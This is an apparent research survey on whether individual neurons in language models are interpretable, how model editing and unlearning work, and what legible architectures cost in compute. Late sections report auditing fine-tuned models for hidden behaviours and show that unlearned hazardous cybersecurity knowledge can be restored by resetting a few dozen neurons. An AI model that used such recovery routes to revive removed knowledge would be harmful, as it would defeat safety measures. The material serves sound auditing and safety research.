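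*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it has a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first test and arguably passes the second, so researchers can agree on the facts about it and still disagree about whether it has a single meaning. Most of the regularizer experiments described earlier measured responses to inputs, so they may have undercounted neurons like this one in ordinary models.

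### Circuits of about 100 neurons

Readable neurons are more useful if a small number of them can account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested whether a few neurons are enough in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. For example, the word after "The athlete that the managers" should be "like", not "likes", because its subject is "managers".

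They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, m, with different parts of the network held at their average activity. The two scores are

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

completeness = (m_rest − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m_full is the preference in the intact model, and m_empty is the preference with every candidate unit held at its average. m_circuit is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and m_rest is the preference when everything except the circuit does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the intact model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.6, the rest gives 0.2 and the empty model gives 0, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

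About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is fewer than one in 2,000. The circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

Earlier researchers had found neurons much worse than SAE features, and Arora and colleagues attribute that result to two choices of method. The first was to treat an MLP's outputs as its neurons, although the weight matrix W₂ has already mixed the neurons' activations together by that point. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

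The other was how to estimate each neuron's importance. A common method changes the input gradually from one sentence to its counterpart and averages the slope of m along the way, but its estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead multiplied the change in a neuron's activity by a slope computed with the nonlinear steps frozen. For SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), this means treating σ(g) as a constant. The new method needs one backward pass, where the older one used ten, and it removed most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

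These circuits should be less vulnerable to the problem found with pruned sparse models, where a search assembled circuits for rules the model had never learned. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons individually using 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones, rather than searching for a combination that worked. They then tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. But verb agreement is a simple task, the sentences were built from templates, and holding the other neurons at their averages is still a fairly weak test.

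In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate step, from the city to its state, and changing them altered the answer. So at least some multi-step reasoning is visible in an ordinary model's neurons.

### Why single neurons might mean anything

The units a developer builds may not match the concepts a network learns. But the nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activities before that step would change the output. Rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, would leave the output essentially unchanged. Arora and colleagues think this difference is why circuits built from neuron activities were so much smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

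This gives features a reason to line up with neurons, but rare features can still share one, as they did in the toy models.

The optimizer may favour the axes too. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the same whatever axes the developer uses. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's gradient by that weight's own typical gradient size, so its path depends on the axes. If the first gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent moves the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, but Adam moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the first axis had pointed along the gradient, the gradient would have been (3.16, 0), and Adam would have moved straight along it.

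Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for this effect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They found that the individual coordinates of the residual stream differ from random directions, although in theory they should not. They ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the difference to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate.

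If this is right, the choice of optimizer could also affect legibility without anyone intending it. However, the finding concerns the residual stream, and a coordinate can behave unusually without having a clear meaning. It doesn't show that Adam makes MLP neurons easier to read, since their nonlinear step already distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

The residual stream may also be where most of the overlap between features occurs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token to carry the outputs of 459,000 neurons and all the attention heads. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression there but not among the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use up more capacity than superposition saved. Another is that a method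 for splitting a model's weights into simple components found fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs.

This would explain how neurons can be readable even though evidence, such as Liu and colleagues' measurements of token vectors, suggests that language models overlap many directions in the residual stream. It is still an expectation, not a measurement of what neurons do.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared single neurons in AlexNet with principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network did and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reasonably blame its design, but the result is still a reason not to assume that neurons are the right unit in every trained network.

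### Larger models use more neurons per token

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), adopts Goodfire's test and extends it to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allows each model the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measures how many neurons the model must keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

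| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The table is better evidence of how much someone would have to read to explain a model's whole computation than of how easy each neuron is to read. Its numbers are consistent with Cammarata's main claim, because a larger model could use more neurons to draw more distinctions, and each one could be easy to read. The numbers are also consistent with Arora's circuits, which explain one choice between two verbs and not everything the model predicts about the next token.

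inneratom-ai also questions how sparse Goodfire's own model is. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts selected for each token, or 7.8 percent, but left a shared expert, which is always on, untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together brings it down to 12 percent for the same loss.

The router's sorting of tokens is a problem here too, as it was in Herbst and colleagues' comparison. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

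None of this tests whether 90 percent of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check that figure.

### Does the answer depend on the test text?

A neuron that looks easy to interpret on ordinary web text might behave differently on unusual input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. The post suggests testing descriptions of neurons on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and attempts to bypass the model's safety training. It also proposes comparing an explanation's predictions of the model's behaviour against a useful baseline, the predictions someone could make by simply reading the prompt.

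The post reports no experiments, but the concern has some support. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. Goodfire's agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than 10 billion tokens of existing text had, so their descriptions generalize to some extent. But the agents wrote that text to fit the descriptions, so it doesn't show how the neurons would respond to inputs the descriptions don't cover.

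Other researchers doubt that the findings change much, according to a Newsroom America (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work inside.

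Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, because they measure different things. Hilton's is a judgement about how much of a model's workings people can explain, while Cammarata's is the share of neurons that someone could label sensibly. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What is left for regularizers to improve

If about 90 percent of poles already have one main function, a penalty that makes neurons more specific can improve only the remaining tenth by that measure. This seems to conflict with the Sparse Transformer results, in which a TopK rule raised the automated interpretability score from 0.605 to 0.866 at equal loss. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions behind those scores from examples, while Goodfire used agents that could run experiments. Better descriptions might raise the ordinary model's score more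 than the sparse model's, since the sparse model has less room to improve.

The two results could also both be true, because the Sparse Transformer work used tiny models. An ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons may have to combine concepts that a modern language model can keep separate. Running Goodfire's methods on the ordinary and sparse models from that study would help distinguish these explanations.

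Judging from InceptionV1, changes that help a network learn may sometimes also make it more legible. Leiphone reports that Cammarata considers better-performing models easier to interpret in general. But batch normalization slightly improved AlexNet's accuracy while greatly reducing the number of units that matched a human concept. Developers would have to measure how each change affects legibility instead of assuming that legibility improves with performance.

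Readable neurons help less in understanding a whole computation than in understanding a small circuit. Suppose 3 percent of neurons, the middle of Cammarata's range for poles, can't be explained. A circuit of 200 neurons would contain about 6 of them. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would include more than 8,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

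Reducing the number of parts and connections is therefore a more promising aim for special training than giving each neuron a clearer meaning. Weight sparsity does this directly. Sparse attention deals with how information moves between tokens, which counts of readable neurons leave out. When Draye and colleagues cut the number of attention heads that GPT-2 needed for a task, they reduced the work of interpreting the model in a way that clearer MLP neurons would not have.

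## Are more legible networks easier to edit?

Nobody has shown that more legible networks are easier to edit. In the one direct test of a training choice, a model pretrained without dropout was slightly easier to edit with one method and no easier with another. Other studies suggest that knowing where a network stores a fact often doesn't help much in changing it. So far, readable neurons have been more useful for checking edits, because researchers can use them to find knowledge that a model only seems to have lost.

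### What counts as a successful edit

Model editing means changing a trained model's response to one input, and to other inputs with the same meaning, without changing the rest of its behaviour. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister.

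| Test | Example question | Right result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Boris Johnson |
| Generality | Who is the UK PM? | Boris Johnson |
| Locality | What team does Messi play for? | same answer as before |

The simplest edit is to fine-tune the model, training it a little more on the corrected example. This tends to overfit. The model learns the new answer to that exact question, but it may still get rephrased versions wrong and change its answers to unrelated questions.

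Locality is harder to achieve for closely related facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore test neighbouring subjects. If an edit moves Paris to Italy, the model should still place Marseille in France. They measure reliability with

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the largest possible increase.

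### Two ways to make an edit

Mitchell and colleagues' method, MEND, trains a small second network, the editor, to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better edit. For a weight matrix W with input vector u, the gradient from one token is δuᵀ, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. If u and δ have 10,000 entries each, the gradient has 100 million, but the editor needs only the 20,000 numbers in the two vectors. It converts them into new vectors u′ and δ′, and the edited matrix is

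W_new = W − αδ′u′ᵀ

where α is a learned step size. The editor starts out leaving u and δ unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary fine-tuning steps. It then learns from many practice edits by minimising

c × L_edit + L_loc

L_edit is the negative log probability that the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question. L_loc measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions on an unrelated question, and c sets the balance between the two. The editor depends on the weights it was trained with, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that it gradually stops working as successive edits change them.

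ReFT, short for representation finetuning, leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) replaces an activation vector h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular vectors of length 1. Rh gives the components of h along those vectors, and the intervention replaces them with Wh + b. Training sets R, W and b. For example, if R picks out only the first coordinate of h = (2, 5, 1), and Wh + b = −3, then h′ = (−3, 5, 1). The developer chooses which layers and token positions to edit. The original weights don't change, so removing the intervention restores the old behaviour.

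### Editing BERT with and without dropout

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained models with and without dropout in one pass through the data. They used BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token.

| Model | Dropout rates | Edited? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 and 10% | yes |
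| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0 and 30% | no |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0, 15% and 30% | no |

They also trained Pythia models with "early dropout", which stops after 35 percent of training. Models trained without any dropout did best on every measure. Their loss was lower, and the Pythia models more often gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differed in one grammatical detail. After fine-tuning, BERT trained without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, 15 percent dropout hurt performance less than 30 percent.

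To test editing, Liu, Bauer and Manning took facts that a dataset expresses in many different phrasings and shuffled the answers within each type of fact. In an invented example, the capital of France might become Rome and the capital of Italy Paris. They trained MEND on 95 percent of the phrasings and tested it on the rest. With enough pretraining, the BERT model without dropout was easier to edit (p < 0.0001 across five random seeds), though they describe these models as only "slightly more editable". With ReFT, the difference was not significant.

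Liu, Bauer and Manning hypothesise that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change more places. This fits the evidence from small networks that dropout increases redundancy, but they didn't count copies in BERT. The model without dropout also predicted better, which could have helped it recognise rephrased questions. Comparing models with equal loss would help rule this out.

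The study's use of MEND also limits the result. Mitchell and colleagues train an editor on some edits and then apply it to new ones, but this study trained and tested its editor on the same facts. The test mixed changed facts with unrelated ones, and the study reports only overall accuracy, so the advantage could have come from more successful edits, less damage to other facts, or both.

Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that ReFT is less sensitive to dropout because it edits within a few perpendicular directions, so the distance between stored copies matters less. A simpler possibility is that ReFT doesn't have to find the copies. The researchers applied it at several layers, including a late one, where it could replace an answer however many earlier parts of the network had contributed to it.

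The study also didn't measure whether dropout made BERT harder to read. A network with many clean duplicates, like those Gale and colleagues found at high dropout rates, could be easy to read but hard to edit.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Liu, Bauer and Manning chose not to look for BERT's facts directly, partly because of Hase and colleagues' results. Hase and colleagues had used causal tracing, a common way of locating a fact, which works as follows:

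1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" and run the model again. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Copy the saved activations for one token at a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the probability returned to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5, and those layers would appear to carry much of the information.

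They compared these effects with the success of an editing method called ROME on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W₂, as a lookup table. If k is the vector of neuron activities at the subject's last token, the layer outputs W₂k, and ROME changes the matrix so that k produces a new output, v*. The simplest such change is

Δ = (v* − W₂k)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

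because (W₂ + Δ)k = v*. ROME adds a correction based on activity for other subjects.

Edits generally did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects, as they should if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME uses by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

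One reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among most layers to explain. But the result also held for generality and locality, and for other editing methods. Even for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what others contributed.

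This weakens the case for using a regularizer to gather each fact into a few layers, since an editor may not need to find those layers. But Hase and colleagues only traced short facts to groups of layers in two models from before 2023, so their experiments don't show whether knowing the individual neurons would help.

### Later answers

Newer work mostly confirms that causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit, partly because its result depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers, in a model that handles both images and text. Reliability was 95.2 percent with tracing and 94.8 percent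 without it. Tracing had a clearer advantage on a more detailed test of generality, where it scored 75.0 percent compared with 70.9 percent.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, the same type as Steerling-8B. In both types, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with these but weren't exactly the same, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits directly.

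Their results also suggest that a more distributed fact isn't always harder to edit. Tracing effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both types of model predicted with equal confidence. Yet edits worked about equally well in both when the new answer was a single token. With longer answers, edits worked much less well in the diffusion models than in the others, because diffusion models fill in an answer in stages and the edit had been optimised only for the stage at which every token was still masked. Optimising the edit for the later stages as well largely fixed this.

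In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that locating a fact can help with editing it. They agree with Hase and colleagues that editing the parts found by tracing often works no better than editing the whole model. They argue that tracing tends to find the parts that turn a fact into an answer, while the fact remains available to other parts.

Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. For athletes, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport, and chose the layers where its accuracy rose quickly. When they edited only the MLPs in those layers, the old answer was less likely to reappear in a multiple-choice question. The model also relearned the old facts more slowly when trained further on half of them. They found this in three models with 7 to 9 billion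 parameters, comparing groups of parts that had the same number of parameters.

Understanding what a part of a network does may help researchers edit it, even if tracing the part's effect on the answer doesn't. A more legible network could make such parts easier to find. But a successful edit doesn't confirm that researchers have found the right part. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a case in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as edits at the supposed location.

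### When one edit changes another fact

The formula for Δ suggests a more specific way that training could make edits easier. Suppose a second subject produces neuron activities k₂. The edit changes the layer's output for that subject by

(v* − W₂k) × (k·k₂) / ‖k‖²

If k and k₂ have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the second subject receives 30 percent of the change meant for the first. If the two subjects activate entirely different neurons, the second receives none.

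A TopK rule could reduce this kind of damage. The Sparse Transformer activates so few neurons on each token that two unrelated subjects should seldom share any. Paris and Marseille would probably share some, such as a neuron for French cities, so an edit to Paris could still affect Marseille. The benefit may also be smaller because ROME's correction already reduces some of the overlap. Testing whether TopK helps would require applying ROME to sparse and ordinary models with the same loss.

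### Steering with neurons

If ordinary neurons are as readable as recent work suggests, researchers may be able to edit behaviour without special training. Shone and Dunlap test this in open models in Part 2 of their study at Anthropic. They chose neurons by looking at the texts that activate them, automated descriptions of them and the tokens they promote. Steering with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

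A vector can steer a model without having a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it was added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but steered toward an unrelated task when added together. Developers who steer with a neuron therefore need to test it at the strength they intend to use, even if its label is accurate at normal levels of activity.

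Reading a model's neurons can also help reveal what fine-tuning has changed. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a test with 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours. An AI auditor correctly identified the behaviour in 40 percent of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. The rate rose to 61 percent when it could also steer along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75 percent when it could read the neurons as well.

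### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Unlearning is a kind of editing that aims to remove knowledge instead of replacing it. Shone and Dunlap tested published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

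Examining neurons helped explain how knowledge still in the models was kept out of their answers. In some models, cybersecurity text disrupted the internal computation, much as a backdoor trigger would. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and was then suppressed near the output. Neurons that were active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with one method. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

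A change to the model's activations along a single direction could have a similar effect. For two unlearning methods, removing the main shift that training had added to the activations raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

A model could pass the three standard tests of an edit and still contain the old fact. These tests check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it does so when the question is rephrased, and whether unrelated facts are unchanged. Developers who want to delete knowledge also need to test whether it returns after retraining, as Shilov and colleagues did after deleting the weights reserved for biology.

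Readable neurons don't make deletion easy, either. For 15 of 18 facts Shone and Dunlap examined, removing the fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez, presumably because the remaining neurons still made a famous Latin American author a likely answer. A regularizer that led a network to store each fact in fewer neurons might make deletion simpler, but only if those neurons didn't also help with other facts.

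### The missing experiment

Researchers still need to train the same model with several regularizers and edit every version in the same way. *Drop Dropout* did this for only one regularizer, at two rates, in one kind of model. Results from models designed to be legible can't replace this experiment. The ParityTransformer was slightly easier to steer than an ordinary model, but that may be because of where researchers steered it. Gao and colleagues tried only two hand-picked edits through their bridges.

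A fair test would vary dropout, weight decay, activity penalties and weight sparsity, with several training runs for each setting. The models would need the same loss, and the test would use only facts that every model predicted correctly before editing. Researchers would have to train a separate MEND editor for each model and try ROME at every layer, because the best layer might differ between models. They would report reliability, generality and locality separately, and check whether further training restored the old facts.

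Researchers would also have to measure legibility and redundancy in each model, since a regularizer could change both. Dropout, for example, might produce neurons that are easy to describe but also lead the network to store each fact in three places. If such models were harder to edit than models with equally clear neurons but fewer copies of each fact, redundancy would be the likely cause. If, among equally redundant models, those with clearer neurons were easier to edit, that would be good evidence that legibility itself helps.

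## What does a more legible network cost?

How much compute a more legible network needs depends mostly on which part of the network the developer restricts. Weight-sparse transformers, which have the smallest circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability, while a mild penalty on neuron activity can make training faster. Researchers report these effects in different units, and several of the figures can't be compared. Developers who optimize a measure of legibility also risk improving the measure without making the network easier to understand.

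### Why a small rise in loss can be expensive

A developer can state the cost as extra loss at equal compute or as extra compute at equal loss. The compute multiplier is the number of times more training compute a method needs to reach the same loss as ordinary training. A scaling curve converts one figure into the other. The curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary next-token models makes loss proportional to C^(−0.06), where C is the training compute. If a more legible model's loss is higher by a fraction g, making up the difference takes a multiplier of

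m = (1 + g)^(1/0.06)

| Rise in loss at equal compute | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 4.9 |
| 20% | 21 |

The multiplier grows so quickly because the curve is shallow. When Draye and colleagues made OLMo-7B's attention sparse, for example, they allowed its loss to rise from 2.25 to about 2.29. That increase is less than 2 percent, but on this curve it is equivalent to losing a quarter of the original training compute.

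Closing the same percentage gap in loss can take more compute in a better model, because some of the loss comes from text that nobody could predict. Suppose this part is 1.86, Madsen and colleagues' estimate for ordinary next-token models, and the rest falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is compute and the exponent is invented for this example. Closing a 2 percent gap then takes 1.6 times the compute when the ordinary model's loss is 2.6, and 5.3 times when it is 2.0. A compute multiplier measured on small models may therefore be wrong for large ones.

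### The reported costs

| Method | Source | Largest model | Compared with | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Gao and colleagues | tens of millions of nonzero weights | ordinary models of similar capability | 100–1,000× compute, in training and in use |
| ParityTransformer | Mack and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | ordinary model of the same size, loss within 1% | 8–14× training compute |
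| Sparse Transformer | Korznikov and colleagues | 5 layers, stream of 256 numbers | ordinary model with equal loss | MLP layers 8× as wide |
| Steerling-8B's concept module | Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | smaller models with and without the module | a "small, fixed" offset in scaling |
| Sparse attention added later | Draye and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | the same model before the change | loss up by about 0.04 |
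| No dropout | Liu, Bauer and Manning | 1.4 billion parameters | the same model with dropout | none: loss was lower |

Only the weight-sparse and ParityTransformer figures are compute multipliers, and they measure different things. Gao and colleagues give a rough range for weight-sparse models that covers both training and use. Mack and colleagues multiply the increase in tokens their model needed by the increase in time per token. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens and took 1.22 times as long on each, which gives about 8. The 205-million-parameter version needed 9.4 times as many and took 1.47 times as long on each, which gives about 14. Mack and colleagues state a range of 8 to 14 for the larger model, but the upper end seems to come from the smaller one.

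Even a loss difference of less than 1 percent affects these numbers. The larger ParityTransformer's loss was 0.7 percent lower than the ordinary model's, so on Madsen's curve the multiplier should be about 7. At the smaller size the ordinary model had the lower loss, and the same correction raises the multiplier from 14 to about 16.

The comparison also depends on the choice of ordinary model. The one with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on only 3 billion tokens, about 2 per parameter. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* used about 20 per parameter, slightly more than the ratio generally considered best for a fixed compute budget. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute, which would make the ParityTransformer's relative compute use higher.

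The Sparse Transformer's MLPs are eight times as wide as the ordinary model's, but its compute grows less than eightfold because its attention layers stay the same size. If the residual stream has d numbers, each layer has about 4d² attention weights. The MLP has 8d² weights in the ordinary model and 64d² in the sparse one, so the sparse model does (64 + 4)/(8 + 4) ≈ 5.7 times as many multiplications per token. If it skipped the output weights of inactive neurons, the ratio would fall to (32 + 4)/(8 + 4) = 3. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so for these tiny models of children's stories, training the sparse one takes roughly 3 to 6 times as much compute, leaving out the layers that convert between tokens and vectors.

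Converting Steerling-8B's offset into a multiplier would require a matching model trained without the concept module. The offset also leaves out the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts.

The dropout result isn't a price for legibility at all, since the study didn't measure legibility.

The methods also differ in how much legibility a developer gets for the money. Weight sparsity, the most expensive method, makes circuits about 16 times smaller at equal loss, but most of the weights remain unexplained. On a stricter test in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, only about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and about 10 percent in another had a reliable description, compared with about 1 percent in a dense model.

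### What the multipliers mean for one training run

Suppose an ordinary model takes 10²¹ operations to train. A developer could use more operations to train a legible model that predicts equally well, or use the same number and accept worse predictions. The last column uses Madsen's curve.

| Method | Multiplier | Operations needed to match the ordinary model | Ordinary run matched with 10²¹ operations | Rise in loss with 10²¹ operations |
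|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 3–6 | 3–6 × 10²¹ | 1.7–3.3 × 10²⁰ | 7–11% |
| ParityTransformer | 8–14 | 8 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²² | 0.7–1.3 × 10²⁰ | 13–17% |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100–1,000 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 32–51% |

Even the low estimate for the weight-sparse model exceeds the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The table's estimates also depend on each multiplier staying constant with scale. Nobody has trained a readable weight-sparse model close to this size, so the real figure could be quite different.

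The developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it on every token. For weight-sparse models, the multiplier applies to both costs. The ParityTransformer is as large as the ordinary model it matches, and most of its multiplier comes from training on more text, so it would probably cost only slightly more to run. The extra text could become a problem if good text is scarce.

### Why scattered zeros save so little time

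If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a network should need about a thousandth as many multiplications as a dense network with the same dimensions. But graphics processors (GPUs), which train most models, can't exploit most of this saving.

A GPU's fastest units, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers. The chip copies a block from main memory into fast memory, multiplies it and writes back the result. It can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. A block of 128 by 128 weights has 16,384 entries. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block contains about 16 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is less than one in ten million.

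The chip's general-purpose cores can handle weights one at a time, but they are much slower than its tensor cores. Gao and colleagues cite about 60 trillion operations per second for the general-purpose cores on Nvidia's H100, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. At those speeds, the general-purpose cores would be faster overall once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights were nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found them more efficient below 1 percent, because finding and fetching scattered weights also takes time.

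Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. A training step does three large multiplications for each weight matrix. The first uses the sparse weights to compute the layer's outputs, and the second uses them to pass the gradient back to the previous layer. The third multiplies two dense matrices to compute the gradient for the weights. If all three took equal time with dense weights, reducing the time for the first two to zero would make training only three times as fast.

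Gao's method allows removed connections to return, so the optimizer needs gradients for the zero weights too. AdamW's running averages also take as much memory as in a dense model. When Gao and colleagues kept these averages only for the most important weights, the models trained noticeably worse.

They argue that weight-sparse models can never be as hardware-efficient as dense ones, because a chip that sends each weight to its own destination needs extra space for wiring. But they see considerable room to improve the training method, which currently leaves many neurons dead. Better methods could reduce the multiplier, even if they can't eliminate it.

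### Progress on sparse hardware and software

Developers can arrange the zeros in a pattern that lets the hardware skip them. Recent Nvidia chips support 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that skipping these zeros can, in theory, double the speed of multiplication. The pattern has to run in the direction in which the chip sums the products, but that direction changes when training passes gradients backward, and weights that fit the pattern in one direction may not fit it in the other. For example, four rows of (1, 1, 0, 0) fit it along each row, but the first column contains four ones.

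The 2:4 pattern is also much less sparse than the models in which Gao and colleagues found small circuits. A model with one nonzero weight in a thousand could skip 999 of every 1,000 multiplications, while the 2:4 pattern lets it skip only half. Gao and colleagues tried the pattern and generally got less than the theoretical doubling in speed.

Other 2026 work shows how hard it is to turn fewer multiplications into less time. *Realizable N:M Sparse Transformer Inference via Search-Kernel Co-Design* (2026) attributes much of the lost speedup to decoding the positions of the nonzero weights and reading memory irregularly. *SlideSparse* (2026) runs still milder patterns on 2:4 hardware. With two zeros in every eight weights, it multiplied matrices 1.10 to 1.23 times as fast on two recent chips at 16-bit precision, where the theoretical limit is 1.33. It reports speedups above 4 at lower precision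 on one of those chips, mostly because the ordinary software there was still slow.

Chips can exploit sparse activity more easily than sparse weights, because they can skip an inactive neuron's whole row of output weights, which sit next to each other in memory. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, by researchers at Sakana AI and Nvidia, presents GPU programs that do this. The programs pack the active neurons' values together as soon as the chip computes them, and switch to ordinary dense storage for the few tokens that activate many neurons.

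| Parameters | Change in training speed | Change in speed when run | Average test accuracy, ordinary and sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
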